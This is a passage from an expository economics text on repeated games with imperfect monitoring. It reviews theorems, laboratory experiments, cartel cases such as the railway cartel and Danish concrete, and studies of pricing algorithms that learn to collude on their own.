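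If stage-game payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so do continuation payoffs. A deviation that barely changes the signal can therefore reduce a player's expected continuation payoff by at most about ε + γ. She weighs this loss by δ and her immediate gain by 1 − δ, so in equilibrium nobody can ever gain more in a single round than

η = (ε + γ) × δ/(1 − δ).

When η is small, the players are close to an equilibrium of the stage game in every round, whatever they have agreed.

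For example, suppose an inspector publishes the actions of ten players chosen at random from n. A player's action then affects the report with probability 10/n, so ε = 0 and γ = 10/n. With δ = 0.99, the limit on the gain from cheating is as follows.

| Players | Largest gain from cheating that any agreement can deter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.099 |
| 100,000 | 0.0099 |

With 1,000 players, the theorem rules out almost nothing. With 100,000, the players can deter only cheating that gains less than 1% of the full range of payoffs. The theorem also rules out equilibria much worse than one-round play, because a large group can't force its members into those either.

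The theorem applies to public and private signals, although players with private signals may coordinate their actions through what each has seen. In a version of Green and Porter's market where the price depends on the firms' average output, the limit shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n. Earlier results by Green (1980) and Sabourian (1990) described only what happens as group size goes to infinity, while Pai and colleagues give a figure for each group size.

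The result depends on noise. If a thousand players each see an exact payoff that depends on everyone's action, they can still detect a single defection, however small its effect. The folk theorem for noisy public signals is consistent with the result because it makes a fixed number of players more patient, whereas Pai and colleagues add players without changing their patience.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) derive a bound on players' incentives that depends on both patience and signal precision. They also prove a folk theorem in which patience and the signals change at the same time, which shows that the bound is tight when players are very patient and signals very imprecise.

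A rough version of such a bound shows how patience, precision and the variance of payoffs are related. A signal can motivate a player only if her continuation payoff varies with it, and that payoff can vary only as much as her actual payoffs do over time. If g is the gain from cheating once, this gives approximately

g² ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × precision × variance of payoffs.

For a signal that is either good or bad, the precision is (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a bad signal under cooperation and q is the probability after one player cheats. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the precision is 1.78. If equilibrium payoffs stay between 0 and 2, their variance is at most 1, so deterring a player from cheating for a gain of 1 requires δ of at least 0.36.

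Suppose the group is ten times as large and each player has a tenth of the effect on the signal, so that q is 0.14. The precision falls to 0.0178, a hundredth of its former value, and the bound requires δ to be at least 0.98. Under this bound, the larger group needs a future about a hundred times as long, unless its members find a signal that distinguishes individual players.

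## What do experiments and markets show about observing results rather than actions?

Theorems about repeated games describe which outcomes players could sustain. In experiments, people also react to how information is presented, so two signals that a game theorist would treat as the same can lead to different behaviour.

### Contributions or earnings

The most direct test compares groups whose members see each other's contributions to a common fund with groups whose members see each other's earnings. Nikiforakis (2010), in *Feedback, punishment and cooperation in public good experiments*, found that the groups that saw earnings cooperated significantly less, although the incentives were the same.

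Nikiforakis's *Contribution and Payoff Feedback in Public Good Experiments with Punishment* describes a British experiment with this design, in which 48 students played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Each round, a player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into the fund, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token in it. All four then learned the fund's total. Half of the groups also saw what each member had put in, and the other half saw what each member had earned. Players could then punish each other by paying 1 token to take 2 from someone else.

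Groups that saw everyone's payoffs had the same information as groups that saw everyone's contributions. A player earns 20, minus her contribution, plus 0.4 times the total contributed. If three players give all 20 and the fourth gives nothing, the total is 60, the three earn 24 each, and the free rider earns 44. Anyone who sees these payoffs can work out that he gave 20 + 24 − 44 = 0. Payoff and action monitoring therefore allow the same strategies in this game.

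Groups that saw contributions kept giving about half of their tokens for all ten rounds. Groups that saw earnings started slightly higher, but their contributions fell steadily after the second round, about as fast as in a similar experiment without punishment. Two groups, one of each kind, began with similar contributions and punishment. By the third round, the average contribution was 20 in the group that saw contributions and 12.25 in the one that saw earnings. In the last round, the averages were 20 and 0.5.

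Players who saw earnings easily identified free riders. Of their punishments, 21.5% went to someone who had given at least as much as the punisher, compared with 33.6% when players saw contributions. But they punished somewhat less often. Nikiforakis's 2010 paper suggests that the feedback format acts as a coordination device. The free rider in the example gains 12 tokens, because he earns 44 and would have earned 32 if he had contributed like the others. To cancel this gain, the other three have to spend 6 tokens between them, which is easier if they agree on what he did wrong. He appears as the one who gave nothing in a list of contributions (20, 20, 20, 0), but as the most successful player in a list of earnings (24, 24, 24, 44).

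The British experiment is small, with six groups for each kind of feedback, and the difference in contributions after the fifth round is significant only at the 10% level. It also doesn't test payoff monitoring in the stricter sense, where a player sees only her own payoff. But it does show that players can behave differently under the two kinds of feedback even when both let them detect the same things.

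### Eighty-nine studies together

In *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, Fiala and Suetens (2017) checked whether this pattern holds more widely. They collected 71 studies of public goods games like the one above and 18 studies of oligopoly games, with about 6,900 participants in all. Every game had more than two players, fixed groups and a limited number of rounds, and players could not talk to each other.

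The table shows the estimated effect of each kind of feedback, holding the others constant. For oligopoly, the scale is 0 when firms play the one-round equilibrium and 1 when they maximize their joint profit.

| Feedback after each round | Share of tokens contributed | Degree of collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's choice | +6 percentage points | +0.49 |
| Each member's payoff | −12 percentage points | −0.64 |
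| Total of the members' choices | No clear effect | +0.41 |
| Own payoff | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Players tend to cooperate more when they see what others did and less when they see what others earned. The last row provides little evidence about oligopoly, because players in nearly every oligopoly experiment learned their own profit.

Most of these comparisons are between studies that may also differ in other ways. Because journals may prefer to publish striking results, Fiala and Suetens also ran their analysis without the experiments designed to test feedback. The effect of seeing others' payoffs remained, but the benefit of seeing total choices in oligopoly did not.

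Fiala and Suetens suggest that seeing others' payoffs may reduce cooperation because players copy whoever earned the most, think more selfishly when they look at earnings, or lose interest in cooperating when they see how unequal the results are. Feedback about payoffs had no significant effect in the first round, so people seem to react to what they see rather than to the knowledge that they will see it. The effect may reverse when players can talk. Fiala and Suetens cite an experiment by Gomez-Martinez, Onderstal and Sonnemans in which firms that could communicate colluded more when they saw each other's profits.

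### Copying the most successful rival

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, designed an experiment to see when firms copy each other. In each market, four firms chose outputs for 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1. Total output would be 49.5 if the firms maximized their joint profit, 79.2 in the Cournot equilibrium and 99 if they competed until the price equalled the cost. The 120 subjects played under five information conditions, with six markets in each.

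| What a firm knew about demand and cost | What it saw after each round | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Others' total output, price, own profit | 82.6 |
| Everything | The same, plus each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| Nothing | Own profit | 93.6 |
| A little | Each firm's output and profit | 96.4 |
| Nothing | Each firm's output and profit | 138.9 |

Firms that knew the market and saw only totals came close to the Cournot equilibrium. When they also saw each rival's output and profit, they competed harder. No group managed to collude, and the price rose above the joint-profit level in only 12 of 1,200 market rounds. By the logic of the folk theorem, the extra information should have helped firms collude, because they could tell who had broken an agreement.

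Imitation explains much of this. Suppose all four firms produce the Cournot output of 19.8 and earn 392 each. If one raises its output to 22, the price falls, and its profit drops to 387 while its rivals' profits drop to 348. The firm earns less than before but more than its rivals, and if they copy it, all four earn 242. While the price is above cost, the firm with the highest output always earns the most, so copying the best performer drives the price down towards cost.

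This experiment can't separate the effect of seeing rivals' outputs from that of seeing their profits, because firms saw either both or neither. Nikiforakis cites a later experiment by Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in which information about individual profits made firms more competitive than information about individual outputs.

Forty rounds may also be too few to judge. Friedman, Huck and colleagues, in *From Imitation to Collusion*, let two or three firms see each other's outputs and profits without telling them how profits were calculated. Within 50 rounds the price had fallen close to cost, as in the earlier experiments. When they extended the game to 1,200 rounds, the firms moved from imitation to collusion.

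### Seeing only a noisy payoff

In the experiments described so far, payoffs followed exactly from actions. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) added randomness and compared three monitoring structures in the same prisoner's dilemma. The design and figures used here come from their 2015 working paper.

A computer matched 206 students in pairs and ended each game with probability 0.1 after every round, which corresponds to δ = 0.9. Every action produced a good or bad signal that was correct 90% of the time. A cooperator earned 46 points if the signal about the other player was good and 8 if it was bad. A defector earned 54 and 16 in the same two cases. Players averaged 42.2 points each when both cooperated and 19.8 when both defected. When only one defected, the defector averaged 50.2 and the cooperator 11.8.

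One group of players saw the other player's action. A second group saw both signals, so the signals were public. A third group saw only the signal about the other player, which gave them exactly as much information as their own payoff did, so they had noisy payoff monitoring much like the earlier example with 90% accurate results. Luck affected payoffs in the same way in all three groups, so only the information differed.

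| | Saw actions | Saw both signals | Saw own payoff only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated in the first round** | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| **Cooperated, all rounds** | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| **Cooperated again after cooperating and getting a bad signal** | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| **Cooperated after defecting and getting a good signal** | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| **Used a lenient strategy (estimate)** | 33% | 48% | 51% |

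The first two rows cover the last four games, when players had experience. Players who saw only their own noisy payoffs cooperated as often as those who saw actions. They chose the same action as their partner slightly less often, in 66% of rounds compared with 72% for players who saw actions.

Aoyagi and colleagues estimated players' strategies by fitting a list of 15 candidate strategies to their choices. Always defecting was common under all three monitoring structures, with an estimated share of 19% to 31%. Among players who saw actions, the most common cooperative strategies were tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action, and grim trigger. Both punish after a single defection.

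Players with noisy information were more often lenient, meaning they did not defect after a single bad signal. With public signals, grim trigger would destroy about 63% of the gain from cooperation, so it is better to be lenient. In the group that saw only their own payoffs, an estimated 20% kept something like a score. The score starts at 0, rises by 1 after a good signal, falls by 1 after a bad one, and stays between −2 and 2. The player defects only when it is negative. About another 10% defected forever after three bad signals in a row. These rules resemble the statistical tests in the theory but use far less evidence.

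The players did not behave as in the simplest belief-free equilibrium. In that equilibrium, a bad signal must lower a player's chance of cooperating by 0.37 if signals are 90% accurate, but by only 0.29 if she sees actions, because less punishment is enough to deter defection when signals are more accurate. In the experiment, the drop was larger with actions (0.35) than with noisy payoffs (0.30). This evidence is weak, since the order reverses in the second round alone. But Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama in which players also reacted more strongly to more accurate private signals, contrary to this equilibrium.

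The experiment shows that people can cooperate on private, noisy evidence in games that last ten rounds on average, far fewer than the general folk theorems need. It doesn't show that their strategies were in equilibrium, so some players might have gained by defecting more. Noise can also do more harm than it did here. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) found that players cooperated less as a public signal became noisier.

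### Price wars on the railways

Market data can show how firms behave with real money at stake, but nobody randomly assigns the firms' information. The best-known case is the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried freight from Chicago to the east coast in the 1880s, before federal antitrust law. The cartel allotted market shares, each railway set its own rates, and a central office reported weekly shipments. A railway's share could fall because a rival had secretly cut its rates or because of bad luck.

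Robert Porter's 1983 study used weekly data on rail grain shipments from 1880 to 1886 and a statistical model to sort the weeks into cooperation and price wars. He estimated that the price was about two-thirds higher in cooperative weeks than in price wars, while the railways carried about a third less grain. Glenn Ellison re-examined the data in 1994 and found that prices behaved in a way largely consistent with Green and Porter's model. He also looked into whether railways had cut prices in secret, which never happens in that model's equilibrium.

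The data show that cooperation broke down and recovered several times. It is harder to tell why each price war began, because a secret price cut and an unlucky week can look the same in the data. We also cannot tell how many of these wars better information could have prevented, because there is no second cartel with the same customers but visible rates to compare.

### Cartels that collected sales figures

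Some modern cartels worked hard to get better information. According to Harrington and Skrzypacz, as summarized by Aoyagi and colleagues, makers of citric acid and vitamins shared their sales figures and moved profits through sales between members, as the lysine cartel did. Aoyagi and colleagues also cite Levenstein and Suslow's (2006) survey of cartel studies, which found that joint sales agencies and industry associations helped cartels by collecting and sharing information.

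These cases are good evidence that the firms did not trust their own sales figures alone to sustain the agreement. Collecting the reports was costly and left evidence for prosecutors, so the members must have expected a benefit. But researchers know mostly about cartels that the authorities caught, and cartels that exchange reports may be easier to catch. The record may therefore miss most firms that collude using only their own results. Some cartels, such as the graphite producers, also kept individual sales secret, so the record does not show that members always want to see more of each other's sales.

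### Published prices for concrete

Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete posted list prices but gave customers large confidential discounts, on average between 25% and 31%. A firm could therefore see which orders it won but not what its rivals had charged. In October 1993, the Danish competition authority decided to publish the firms' actual prices, hoping that buyers would shop around.

Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, studied what happened after the authority began publishing concrete prices. The authority collected invoices from 18 plants in three regions for two grades of concrete. Every quarter, usually with a three-month delay, it published each plant's list price, the average price customers paid, and the average price of the five cheapest sales, all for the first month of the quarter. Between January and October 1994, average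 concrete prices rose by 19%, while consumer prices rose by 1.9%. Around Aarhus, the prices of different firms also moved closer together. The authority stopped publishing in 1996.

Albaek and colleagues checked several other explanations. The construction industry was recovering, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994 but remained below its 1991 level. A capacity shortage in 1994 is unlikely, because firms used only about 41% of their capacity in 1987, when they produced over 50% more. Wages and energy prices hardly moved, and cement became cheaper.

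The differences between regions support the same conclusion. Prices rose most in Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly the whole local market. They rose much less in Copenhagen, where the authority sampled only half of the plants, and in northern Jutland, where the plants were so far apart that each already had little competition.

Albaek and colleagues conclude that publishing prices probably allowed the firms to compete less. The firms could now monitor each other's actions after a delay, because each could see which plant had undercut the others. A plant could still have cut its prices unseen in the two months of each quarter that the authority did not sample, so even a partial view of rivals' actions may have been enough to reduce competition.

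This is still a single episode, with seven quarterly observations and no comparable market where prices went unpublished. The average price of all concrete moved much less than the prices of the two published grades, so firms might have raised the prices the authority was watching and given their discounts elsewhere.

Huck and colleagues had drawn the opposite lesson from their experiment. They noted that European authorities often let trade associations publish only industry totals, and argued that it would be better to tell all firms about their rivals' outputs and profits. The difference in what firms saw helps reconcile the two results. The Danish authority published prices, which are actions, but didn't reveal which firms earned the most. The subjects in the experiment also saw profits, so they could copy the most profitable firm. The Danish firms and the subjects also differed in experience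 and in how long they expected to compete, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the kind of signal alone.

### Pricing algorithms

Firms increasingly let software set their prices, so it matters what a program can learn from results alone. Huck and colleagues simulated four firms that see only their own profits and follow a simple rule. If a firm's last change in output raised its profit, it makes another small change in the same direction, and otherwise it reverses. Output settled around 14.35 per firm, close to the 12.4 that maximizes joint profit and well below the Cournot output of 19.8. When all the firms happen to cut output at the same time, their profits rise, so they all keep cutting. Human subjects who saw only their own profits produced over 23 each, more than the Cournot output.

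In a 2021 paper on algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring, Emilio Calvano and co-authors placed two or more pricing programs in a market like Green and Porter's, with a noisy common price. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run profit from each action and updates the estimates after every round. Nobody told them to collude, and they could not communicate. Given enough time, they learned to hold back output and to respond to low prices with price wars that were harsh at first and then faded. As in the theory, both cheating and bad luck set off these wars.

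These are simulations, and the programs need a long time to learn. They show that observing noisy results can be enough for an algorithm to learn to punish on its own, but they don't show how often this happens in real markets, where competing firms may use different software and conditions change.

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, ask which of the many possible equilibria such learners will end up in. Their answer is a theorem, and the learning process behind it uses statistical tests:

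1. Each player holds a belief about the others' strategies and plays close to the best response to it for a long stretch of rounds.
2. She then tests whether what she observed is consistent with that belief.
3. If the test rejects the belief, she draws a new one at random.
4. If the belief passes, she usually keeps it, but now and then she draws a new one anyway. The better she expects to do under her current belief, the less often this happens.

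The result comes from the last step. In the simplest version, a player whose expected value is V explores with probability ξ^V, where ξ is a small number. With ξ = 0.01, a player with a value of 1 explores 1% of the time, and a player with a value of 2 explores 0.01% of the time. The worst-off player is therefore by far the most likely to upset the current arrangement. In the long run, the arrangements that last give the worst-off player as much as possible.

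Wang and Wu prove that suitable learning settings lead to collusion in repeated Cournot competition if firms are patient enough, remember enough past signals and have accurate enough monitoring. Even the least profitable firm then earns more than in the Cournot equilibrium. For identical firms, profits can come as close as one likes to the monopoly level. A longer memory never lowers the payoff that learning selects for the worst-off player.

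The learning model covers both action monitoring and payoff monitoring, provided that the signals are informative enough to test beliefs about the other firms. Firms must also know how profits depend on outputs to work out a best response. The theorem describes where firms eventually spend most of their time in the limit where exploration and testing errors become extremely rare, but a real market might change long before then.

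Firms that see the same results can reach very different prices, depending on how they learn from them. Firms that copy the rival with the highest profit drive the price down to cost, while firms that test their beliefs and leave a profitable arrangement alone can end up close to the monopoly price.
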